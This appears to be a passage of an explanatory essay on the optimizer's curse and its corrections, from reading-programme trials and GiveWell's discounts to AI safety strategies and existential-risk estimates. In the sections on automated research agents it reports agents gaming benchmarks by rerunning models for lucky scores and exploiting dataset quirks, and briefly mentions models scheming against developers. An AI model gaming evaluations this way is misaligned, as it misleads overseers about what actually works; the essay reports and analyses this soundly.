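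### Estimating the winner's effect without comparable trials

In **sample splitting**, described earlier, the authority chooses a winner with half the pupils and estimates its gain with the other half. It doesn't need to know how much programmes vary, but its choice is less reliable. With ten programmes, the winner's average true gain falls from 2.7 to 2.5 points, and the standard error of the new estimate rises from 2 to 2.8 points. In cross-fitting, the authority makes better use of the data by swapping the two halves, repeating the process and averaging the results. Mudd and colleagues point out that splitting works only when experiments are large, which limits how many a company can run.

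Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, use all the data both to choose the winner and to estimate its gain. Their conditional method corrects for the fact that only a high enough estimate could have won. Suppose the winning programme has an estimated gain of 5.4 points and the runner-up has 4.2, with independent errors and standard errors of 2. The winner would have lost with an estimate below 4.2, so its estimate must come from the part above 4.2 of the bell curve of its possible estimates. The method finds the true gain for which 5.4 would be the median of that part, which is about 3.8 points.

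The correction depends on how close the runner-up's score was to the winner's. If the runner-up had scored only 1 point, the corrected estimate would be almost 5.4, because the winner would have won even with much worse luck.

A close contest also makes the result very uncertain. The ordinary 95% interval for the winner runs from 1.5 to 9.3 points, but the conditional one runs from about −7 to 9. If the true gain were very low, an estimate above 4.2 would be extremely unlikely, but any that occurred would probably be only slightly above 4.2, as 5.4 is. The data therefore provide little information about how low the true gain might be.

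Andrews and his co-authors therefore also propose a hybrid method. As *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) describes it, the analyst first calculates intervals wide enough to cover all the candidates' true effects at once, then applies the conditional correction, assuming that the winner's true effect lies inside its wide interval. In the example, if the first set of intervals has 99.5% coverage, the lower limit can't fall below about −1.6.

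This makes the guarantee weaker. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid intervals have the right coverage on average over possible winners, but not necessarily for each one. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) illustrates the difference. A researcher assessing drug A because it won needs a guarantee that holds when drug A wins, but the average guarantee may be enough for a researcher asking whether the winning treatment's effect has changed, whichever treatment it is.

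These methods give a higher estimate than shrinkage (3.8 points instead of 2.7) because they don't use the information that most reading programmes produce gains near 2 points. Leaving this information out is an advantage if the authority doubts it, but discards useful evidence if it is sound.

Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulations and found that none was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting did best when the treatments had similar effects. The uncorrected estimate did best when one treatment was much better than the others, because that treatment nearly always won, leaving little bias to remove. For moderate differences, methods that repeatedly resample the data often had low average squared errors. The hybrid method was more stable than these methods, but its intervals were wider than necessary.

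A company that follows this advice has to guess how much its treatments differ, which is what it ran the experiment to find out. Removing bias also usually makes an estimate noisier. A company that wants to forecast the winner's performance may accept the extra noise, but one deciding whether to replace a well-tested web page may no longer be able to tell whether the new version is better.

### Correcting for missing studies

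Neither shrinkage nor sample splitting can recover trials that nobody published. To correct a meta-analysis for those trials, analysts have to use the available evidence to infer what is missing.

In a **selection model**, analysts estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, then give extra weight to the nonsignificant ones. Suppose many teams run 225-pupil tutoring trials with a true gain of 2 points, and nonsignificant results are a tenth as likely to be published as significant ones. The published trials will average about 3.8 points. Counting each published nonsignificant trial ten times brings the average back to 2. But analysts have to estimate the figure of a tenth, mainly from how sharply the number of results drops just below the significance threshold, which they can't do reliably with only a dozen trials.

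In **small-study regression**, analysts fit a line to show how estimates rise with the standard error, then extend it to a standard error of zero, which an infinitely large trial would have. The result depends on the shape of the line. Suppose journals publish only significant tutoring trials, with 225, 900 or 3,600 pupils, and their estimates average about 5, 2.8 and 2 points respectively. A line based on the standard error, with more weight on the larger trials, predicts a true gain of about 1.1 points, while a line based on its square predicts about 1.85. Regression can also remove real differences between small and large trials.

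In **Bayesian averaging**, analysts fit several such models and give more weight to those that predict the data better. They don't have to pick one method, so it is harder for them to favor the one with the most convenient answer. Averaging can still fail if every model in the set is wrong.

Carter, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2019) tested many corrections on simulated psychology studies, and none worked well in every situation. In a more realistic test, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) compared published meta-analyses in psychology with large replications on the same topics, in which many laboratories followed a preregistered plan. The effects in the meta-analyses were much larger on average, and three standard corrections did not bring them substantially closer to the replications.

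Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2023) later applied Bayesian averaging to such comparisons and reported better agreement with the replications. The result is encouraging, but they tested their own method on a small set of topics from one field.

It is also unclear how much of the gap the corrections should have removed. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) reanalysed Kvarven and colleagues' data and argued that the gap remains unexplained. A meta-analysis covers many versions of an experiment, while the laboratories all repeated one version. If that version happened to have a weak effect, even a perfect correction for publication bias would leave a gap. The corrections are therefore most useful as a warning that the published studies can't establish the size of an effect when reasonable methods give very different answers.

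### Preventing the bias

Researchers can prevent some of the selection by registering a trial's main outcome and planned analysis before the trial starts. This works only if somebody compares the register with the published articles. Registration also doesn't ensure that a trial will be published, as trials of the newer antidepressants showed.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They compared trials published before 2000, when the ClinicalTrials.gov registry opened, with those published afterwards. More than half of the earlier trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome, but very few of the later ones did. Researchers in the later trials had registered that outcome in advance.

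One explanation is that registration stopped researchers from choosing the most favourable outcome after seeing the data. But heart care also improved over these decades, so a new treatment had less benefit to add. Researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first, and other standards for running and reporting trials became stricter. The sample is small, and a comparison of two periods can't separate these causes.

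Other evidence could help distinguish between these explanations. If the earlier researchers switched outcomes, the outcomes in their original protocols should differ from those in their articles. If better care was the cause, patients in the later control groups should have had fewer heart attacks and deaths than those in the earlier ones.

A **registered report** goes further than registration because a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. This removes the incentive to search for a significant result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis far less often than ordinary articles. Less bias probably explains much of the difference, but researchers may also use the format for ideas they doubt, including replications of disputed findings.

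None of these rules removes the optimizer's curse, which arises even when every trial is sound and published. An independent replication does remove it, as long as people report the new result whatever it is and don't simply average it with the first one. The authority also doesn't need to know τ to use a replication. However, Mudd and colleagues consider large-scale replication too expensive for a company that tests thousands of changes, and replication is slow when the outcome takes decades to appear.

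### How GiveWell discounts its evidence

For deworming, GiveWell relies on a long-run follow-up of one trial, which found that treating children for worms raised their adult incomes by 10%. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) multiplies this effect by 0.13, reducing it to about 1.3%. GiveWell makes this adjustment because nobody has replicated the result and because it looks implausibly large given the much smaller effects on things like years of schooling.

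The discount depends on the evidence. GiveWell keeps 74% of the estimated effect of vitamin A supplements, because the trials may be weaker and it is less sure how the supplements prevent deaths. It barely discounts the estimated effect of seasonal malaria medicine, because that estimate comes from a meta-analysis of trials it considers well conducted. The discounts work like shrinkage, but GiveWell sets them by judgement rather than a formula.

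Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's contest for criticism, argues that its ranking still favours programmes with noisy estimates. He would put a range on every input, simulate the possible results, and rank programmes by a pessimistic figure such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell replies that this would penalise uncertain programmes twice, because its inputs already include the discounts. In its simplified model of a bed-net campaign in Uganda, the nets are 18 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, but only 7 times at the 25th percentile. Haber's rule would therefore rank the campaign below a programme that was certain to be 8 times as cost-effective as cash. If 18 is the best estimate, a donor who wants to do the most good on average would do better to choose the nets.

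GiveWell admits it has sometimes taken noisy data at face value. To account for insecticide resistance, it reduced the estimated effect of bed nets by 59% in Chad but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. The resistance tests are so noisy that results within many countries range from 0% to 100%. GiveWell also assumed that rotavirus causes 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria. In these cases noise may have made good programmes look bad, so shrinkage should raise some estimates as well as lower others.

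titotal is not fully convinced by GiveWell's defence. It seems to treat each programme in isolation, without allowing for GiveWell's own choice among them. If one programme remains much more uncertain than another after the same scrutiny, GiveWell may still treat their estimates as equally reliable.

This objection matters only if the discounts are wrong. If each adjusted estimate equalled the average true value of programmes with similar evidence, choosing the highest would add no bias, as with the product tests. But discounts based on judgement contain errors, and picking the highest estimate favours programmes whose discounts are too small. GiveWell says it can't tell whether its deworming discount is too large or too small, because it never observes the true effect. GiveWell's argument is sound in principle, but nobody has shown that its discounts are accurate enough to support it.

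Adam Salisbury, who wrote GiveWell's document, also posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader there argued that the curse may not matter much if a few programmes are far better than the rest, since ordinary errors would rarely make a poor programme look better than those few. This is plausible, but the argument depends on very large errors being rarer than very large true effects.

Another reader objected to multiplying by a constant. If the deworming trial had found a 100% increase in income, a factor of 0.13 would turn it into 13%, which is more than the trial actually reported. But a result that extreme would be a reason to suspect a mistake. Shrinkage with bell curves has the same flaw, because the weight it gives an estimate doesn't depend on the estimate's size. GiveWell could avoid the problem by choosing smaller factors for less plausible results.

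### The cost of correcting too much

Correcting too strongly can mean rejecting interventions that work. Suppose again that a reading programme is worth its cost only if it raises scores by at least 3 points. With a weight of 0.2, a 225-pupil trial must measure a gain of at least 7 points for the corrected estimate to reach 3. If the programme's true gain is 4 points, the chance of measuring a gain that large is only about 7%.

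This strictness is reasonable if the authority has to decide immediately, because most programmes with promising small trials aren't worth their cost. But the authority could run a larger trial first. With 3,600 pupils, the weight rises to 0.8, an estimate of 3.25 points is enough, and the same programme passes 93% of the time.

A larger trial helps less if the authority underestimates how much programmes vary. If it believes τ is 0.5 points instead of 1, it will reject the programme half the time even with 3,600 pupils. *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint* found a similar problem in simulations of medical trials. Shrinkage worked very well when all treatments had equal effects, but it gave more biased estimates than no correction when their effects differed widely. The paper suggests that shrinkage may suit situations where overestimating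 a benefit is worse than underestimating it.

Correcting twice has a similar effect. If one analyst shrinks the winner's 5.4 points to 2.7 and another, unaware of this, applies the formula again, the estimate falls to 2.1. For this reason, van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman want researchers to keep reporting the original estimate and its standard error, so that later analysts can combine trials before shrinking the estimates. As titotal notes, analysts also overcorrect when they treat errors that programmes share as independent, because a shared error doesn't help one programme beat another.

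Rejecting a good programme is a hard mistake to notice, because there may never be another trial to show what pupils missed. An authority that adopts a weak programme can at least measure the disappointing results.

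## How selection affects the case for AI strategies

Researchers can test some strategies for making AI safer in much the same way as they test reading programmes. They train a model with a new method, measure how it behaves, and try the method again on different data or a different model. But nobody can run a trial to find out whether an international treaty on AI would work, or whether AI threatens humanity more than nuclear war does. People have to judge these questions by argument, and selection can make arguments look stronger than they are, just as it can inflate trial results.

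### A search by AI agents

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong AI model using only the judgements of a weaker one. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with tools for running experiments. The agents proposed training methods, tested them on small models and shared their findings on a forum.

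The main task was to train a model to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach if it trained on correct answers. If those accuracies are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% using only the weak teacher's answers scores 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best scored 0.23. Within five days, the agents found a method that scored 0.97. This took about 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

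The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding. In a final trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, one of the methods improved the result by only half a point, too small a change to distinguish from noise.

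The two accounts disagree about which method went into the final trial, so these results may not show a single method declining from 0.97 to nothing. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the trial used the most effective method, whereas Wen and colleagues describe one that had scored 0.78. Their account is more detailed, so the method that scored 0.97 has probably never been tested on a commercial model.

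### Luck, fit to the data and a new setting

Selection could easily have inflated the 0.97. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and see each score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this meant the test data were used to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same model many times with different random starting points, kept the version with the best score, and used it to train the next generation. This is like running the same tutoring trial repeatedly and reporting only the best result.

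However, luck alone is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. If chance typically moved a method's score by 0.05 from one run to the next, the best of 100 equally good runs would be about 0.13 too high. For luck to lift the best score from 0.23 to 0.97, chance would typically have to move scores by about 0.3, which is very large on this scale. The score of 0.94 on mathematics also suggests that the method had real merit, although the researchers allowed some retuning on the new tasks, which may have raised that score a little.

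The agents could also find methods that worked only because of quirks in the data. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, an agent ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. But Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting such patterns also did well on the harder questions they had set aside as a check, because those questions shared the same patterns. This kind of check helps catch methods that did well by luck, but it can miss methods that exploit a flaw running through the whole dataset.

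The trial on the commercial model changed the model, the data, the training system and the measure of success at once. Wen and colleagues suspect the method failed because they didn't get a clear enough signal from the model, which they had asked to choose between two replies without reasoning first. Their result is therefore weak evidence about selection, and a gain within the noise doesn't rule out a useful gain.

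Researchers would have to change one thing at a time to separate these causes. They could first score the winning method once on new chat questions from the same sources, using the same models. Any fall from 0.97 would be due to luck in the original search. A further fall on chat questions from other sources would suggest that the method relied on quirks in the data. A fall on a larger model with the original questions would suggest that the method depended on the small models.

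The comparison with the human researchers has a similar problem. The agents' 0.97 was the best of very many attempts, while the humans' 0.23 was the best of four methods. Even if both groups were equally skilled, the one with more attempts would probably have reported the higher score.

### A search that held up better

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a similar search with better safeguards. The search covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small model.

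The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, but they never saw the test questions. A method's combined score was zero unless it improved the model's score on every benchmark. The researchers also kept another benchmark secret from the agents.

For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on this unseen benchmark. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In an automated audit, where another AI model invents situations meant to provoke the bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

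Of these tests, the audit is the least affected by selection, because nobody had used it to choose a method. For the audit and the larger models, Chen and colleagues picked the leading method that did best on the unseen benchmark. They then scored the larger models on that same benchmark, so some of the luck in the choice may have carried over to those scores. The audit shows only that the methods did better than no treatment, not how much of their original gain remained.

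Chen and colleagues note that the winning score for each behaviour is biased upwards because it is the highest from roughly 150 methods. On a benchmark of 200 questions marked right or wrong, the standard error can be as high as 3.5 percentage points. With an error that large, the best score would be about 9 points too high if all 150 methods were equally good, although averaging several benchmarks would reduce this. Some agents tried to exploit the noise by rerunning the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those cases were reruns of this kind.

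The best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who covered seven of the ten behaviours. This comparison was also uneven, because it set about 150 methods per behaviour against about four human ideas. The researchers also could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct one.

Choosing methods for their safety scores may have hidden a loss in the model's ability to follow instructions. The researchers rejected any method that caused a statistically significant drop in general abilities, but their instruction-following test could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop was statistically significant, but chance is an unlikely explanation for drops in all ten.

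Agents that tried to improve only one benchmark did not find methods that generalised. This makes sense, because a method is less likely to do well through luck or a quirk of the test on several different benchmarks than on one. Using several benchmarks may therefore help explain why these methods held up better than those from April. But the two studies tackled different problems, and training a model out of a well-known fault may be easier than weak-to-strong supervision.

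### How selection inflates arguments

Suppose a foundation wants to fund one of 20 strategies for making AI safer, such as a treaty, a licensing law or research into how AI models work internally. It can't test most of them, so it has to estimate their benefits from the arguments for them. Several of the mechanisms that inflate trial results can inflate these estimates too.

People discard most ideas before writing them down. A researcher mentions an idea to colleagues and drops it if they seem unimpressed, while the compelling ideas go into papers, talks and funding applications. The foundation therefore can't see how many ideas people discarded to arrive at its 20 strategies, and no regulator keeps a list of the discarded ones. If the foundation picks the strategy with the most convincing case, that case will tend to overstate the strategy's benefits because of the optimizer's curse, even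 if every author was honest.

Advocates have more freedom than researchers analysing a trial. An advocate might estimate a strategy's value by multiplying five numbers, such as the probability that dangerous AI arrives soon and the probability that governments adopt the strategy. If she sets each number at 1.5 times the middle of its reasonable range, the result will be 7.6 times too high, even though each number looks reasonable on its own. She can also choose how to frame the facts. If AI progress speeds up, she can call the strategy urgent, and if it slows down, she can say there is now time for the strategy to work. Different facts would have led her to the same conclusion, which is the same problem that Gelman and Loken describe in data analysis.

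Selection also affects who evaluates the arguments. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* describes a model in which each person judges an argument's strength with some random error. People who find the first round of arguments weak lose interest, while the others hear more. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the detailed arguments believe the conclusion, partly because the doubters never heard them.

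Suppose 1,000 people hear a brief case for a strategy, and 100 find it convincing enough to study further. If 90 of them remain convinced, a survey of well-informed people will find 90% support. If all 1,000 had studied the detailed case, support might have been far lower.

Surveys of experts can't easily separate this kind of selection from learning. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* notes that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents in a survey of philosophers. Believers may be more likely to take up the subject, or studying it may persuade people. The same uncertainty applies to people who work on AI risk. Researchers could learn more by paying randomly chosen people to study the arguments in depth and asking for their opinions before and after.

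Ignoring the experts would not solve the problem. People outside the field know less about it, and those who rejected the arguments when they first heard them are also a selected group.

### Where the comparison with trials fails

The biggest difference is that nobody knows an argument's standard error. Researchers can calculate a trial's standard error from how much the pupils' scores vary, but an argument provides no such data. Disagreement between experts is a poor substitute, because experts can agree closely when they share a mistaken assumption, and can disagree widely when they interpret a question differently, even if each gives a good answer. Without a standard error, the foundation can't calculate how much to shrink an estimate.

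Strategies also share many errors. Most of the 20 may depend on similar assumptions about how quickly AI will improve. A mistake in those assumptions wouldn't help one strategy beat another, just as a flawed test used in every reading trial wouldn't help one reading program beat another. But the mistake would still matter if the foundation were choosing between AI safety and malaria prevention.

Finally, leading ideas attract extra scrutiny. A critic can find a flaw in an argument on the day it appears, whereas the estimate from a tutoring trial stays the same until somebody repeats or reanalyses the trial. If the strongest-looking arguments have survived a lot of criticism, they may be less inflated than untested ones.

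Scrutiny helps more when people can settle their disagreements. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) doubts that this is possible for threats to humanity, because no experiment can measure the probability of extinction. The post cites a forecasting tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute offered participants money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. This suggests that debate can leave large errors in place, though it doesn't show that the estimates were too high.

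The same selection affects arguments against a strategy. Opponents of a licensing law can try out many objections and repeat the one that audiences like best. They can also choose the highest reasonable estimate of what the law would cost. A foundation that discounts the arguments for the law but not the objections would end up biased against the law.

### A model of ranked risks

titotal built a simulation to find out how much the optimizer's curse could inflate estimates of existential risk, which here means the probability that a threat wipes out humanity. It works as follows:

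1. It gives each of 100 threats a true probability of causing extinction. The lowest possible value is 1 in 10 million, and each tenfold increase in risk is ten times as rare.
2. It multiplies each true probability by a random error. About 68% of the resulting estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth.
3. It picks the threat with the highest estimate and compares that estimate with the true probability.

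In a typical run, the top threat seems to have about a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, but its true chance is about one in a million. The median overestimate is a factor of about 60,000.

titotal bases the size of the errors on how widely experts disagree in surveys. The assumption that true risks follow a power law is harder to justify. titotal chose it because the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow power laws, but concedes that these patterns describe large and small events of one kind, not different kinds of threat.

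The overestimate stays large under many other assumptions. With only ten threats, it is still about 1,000-fold. Even if the evaluator tends to underestimate every threat by a factor of 1,000, the top estimate is typically about ten times too high. The overestimate disappears only if several assumptions change together or one becomes very extreme.

titotal also compared 50 speculative threats with 50 well-evidenced ones. Both kinds had the same distribution of true risks, but typical errors were a factor of 100 for the speculative threats and a factor of 10 for the others. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-evidenced one, although the well-evidenced threat was really about four times as dangerous. For comparison, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in his book *The Precipice* that AI poses about 100 times as much existential risk as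 nuclear war. titotal points out that someone who considers the AI estimate much less certain could reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the bigger threat.

This conclusion assumes that the two kinds of threat are equally dangerous on average. They may not be. Some threats, perhaps including asteroids, are well understood because people have measured them and found them small. Strong evidence that one threat is small doesn't show that a poorly understood threat is small too.

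### What produces the factor of 50,000

On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, titotal's true risks have a standard deviation of only 0.43 steps, while the errors have a standard deviation of 2. Less than 5% of the variance in the estimates therefore comes from real differences between threats. If τ and s are these two standard deviations, and both follow bell curves, the earlier formulas for choosing the best of N options give:

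overestimate in factors of ten = e(N) × s² / √(τ² + s²)

The power law isn't a bell curve, but the formula still puts the overestimate at about 80,000. This is close to the simulated result, so the formula can show roughly how much each assumption matters.

| Spread of true risks (τ) | Typical error (s) | Number of threats | Typical overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 2 | 100 | 80,000 times |
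| 2 | 2 | 100 | 3,500 times |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 13 times |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 times |

If the true risks varied as much as the errors, the estimate for the top threat would still be thousands of times too high. The overestimate would be modest only if the errors were also much smaller. So the overestimate is larger because the true risks vary so little, but the large errors matter more.

However, the assumed distribution also almost rules out a serious threat from the start. Each threat has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true risk of 1% or more, so about one list in 1,000 would contain such a threat. On a typical list, the largest true risk is about 1 in 70,000. Under these assumptions, an estimate of 1% for any threat is almost certainly far too high.

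A small change to this assumption makes a big difference. Suppose that one of the 100 threats has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity and the other 99 follow titotal's distribution. A threat with an estimated risk of 5% would then be the dangerous one about 22% of the time. Most estimates of 5% would still be far too high, but the average true risk of threats with that estimate would be about 1.1%.

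This average is more useful than the median overestimate for deciding what to work on, because a small chance of a very large risk can matter more than the typical case. Even under titotal's original assumptions, a threat with an estimated risk of 3% has a median true risk of about 0.00004% but an average true risk of about 0.002%, or 50 times as high. The average is still far below 3%, so the model does give a reason to distrust high estimates. But how much to lower them depends heavily on how likely serious threats were in the first place, and the model can't provide evidence about that.

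### Replies to the model

One reader of titotal's post argued that the choice of parameters fully explained the result, because the simulated threats differed too little and the errors were too large. titotal then tried a wider range of true risks and somewhat smaller errors. In one run, the most dangerous threat was about 10 million times as dangerous as the least dangerous. The median overestimate fell but was still more than 100-fold. This supports the claim that the top estimate is likely to be much too high, but not the figure of 50,000.

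Another reply is that people came to worry about AI independently. In titotal's model, groups working separately would usually rank different threats first, yet many real lists have AI at or near the top. According to titotal, this is because early writers on AI risk influenced the rationalist and effective altruism communities, which shaped how others thought about existential risk. A reader objected that this can't easily explain why the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, or academics in China, worry about AI, since they come from different intellectual traditions.

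Both could be partly right. People from different traditions can still read the same books or rely on the same mistaken analogy, and then their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But if they reached their conclusions before encountering each other's arguments, random errors would rarely lead them to the same threat.

The same reader pointed to newer evidence, such as AI systems' hacking abilities and signs that some models scheme against their developers. Evidence that appeared after AI had reached the top of people's lists works a little like a replication, since selection among the early estimates can't have inflated it. It is weaker, though, because people choose which incidents to publicise. It also concerns what AI systems can do and how they behave, rather than the probability of extinction.

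The threat with the highest estimate may still be the best one to work on, even if that estimate is far too high. As with the reading programmes, choosing the option with the highest estimate works best when all the estimates are equally reliable. They are equally reliable in titotal's main model, but not when speculative threats are compared with well-evidenced ones.

The optimizer's curse alone doesn't imply that funders should divide their money between several threats, though some readers concluded that they should. If every extra dollar did as much good as the last, a funder would do the most good on average by spending everything on the option that looks best. Spreading the money makes sense if extra spending on one threat does less and less good, which is plausible for a large funder.

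A funder can't choose a strategy from a ranking of risks alone, because a large risk may be very hard to reduce and a smaller one may have a cheap remedy. The funder also has to estimate how much its money would change the outcome, and this estimate is another source of error.

### Can anyone calculate the correction?

Chris Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, disputed in 2019 that shrinkage can solve this kind of problem. He agreed that the optimizer's curse is a serious threat when people compare projects whose uncertainties they poorly understand. But shrinkage requires choosing an average and a spread for the projects' true values, and he thought nobody could defend any particular choice in such cases. He warned against using a formula that creates more difficulties than it solves.

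He gave the example of treating children for worms in places where most infections are light. The case for doing so relies on extrapolating from a study in a place with much heavier infections, using a series of discounts and assumptions to allow for the differences. He doubted that even careful people could do this reliably.

Smith recommended favouring projects that look good under several different models and being sceptical of those that look good under only one. He also suggested gathering more information and improving society's general ability to deal with problems as they arise, so that less depends on predicting them.

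Critics replied that this is sensible advice for any uncertain estimate, even for a project chosen at random, so it isn't a specific remedy for the optimizer's curse. Choosing the project that looks good under the most models can also lead to disappointment, because the models may happen to overestimate that project, especially if they share assumptions.

A foundation that refuses to choose an average and a spread, and instead takes every estimate at face value, still makes a strong assumption. It acts as if true values varied so widely that errors hardly mattered. GiveWell agreed that the threat was real but had not found a promising general adjustment, so it focused on checking the deworming evidence and funding research that might prove its conclusions wrong.

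The critics are right that every method of choosing is subject to the curse, but that doesn't help a foundation decide which average and spread to use. If several choices seem reasonable but favour different strategies, the formula can't determine which strategy is best. The foundation can still use it to see which assumptions the decision depends on.

### When a strategy might do harm

The choice of assumptions matters most when a strategy could make things worse. For example, a strict licensing law might move AI development to a country with weaker rules. Technical fixes can also backfire. Chen and colleagues note that training a model to behave more consistently can reinforce bad tendencies it already has.

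Suppose a strategy with no effect has a value of zero, and the true values of strategies are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Half of all strategies are then harmful. The foundation estimates one strategy's value at +3. The table shows how the corrected value and the chance of harm depend on the typical error in such estimates.

| Typical error | Corrected value | Chance that the strategy is harmful |
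|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | Less than one in 10 million |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 43% |

With an error of 2, the shrinkage formula reduces the estimate from 3 to 0.6, a fifth of its original size. The true value could still differ from 0.6 by about 0.9 in either direction, so it has about a one in four chance of being below zero. With an error of 0.5, the estimate shrinks only a little and the chance of harm is negligible. So when errors are larger than the real differences between strategies, selection can leave doubt about whether a strategy helps or harms, as well as about how much it helps.

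The strategy's expected value is positive despite the 25% chance of harm, so it may still be the best option if it costs little. But if the foundation could find out the true value before committing, it could drop the strategy if it proved harmful, which would raise the expected benefit from 0.6 to about 0.73. This is a reason to prefer strategies that the foundation can start small and stop if they go badly, although a small start won't help if the harm takes years to appear.

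The result also depends on how good strategies are on average, which is the kind of number that Smith thought nobody could defend. If the average were +1 instead of zero, the same estimate of +3 with an error of 2 would be corrected to 1.4, and the strategy would have about a 6% chance of being harmful. If the average were −1, the corrected value would be −0.2 and the chance of harm about 59%, so the foundation would do better to reject the strategy. With an error of 0.5, even an average of −1 would leave a corrected value of 2.2 and a negligible chance of harm.
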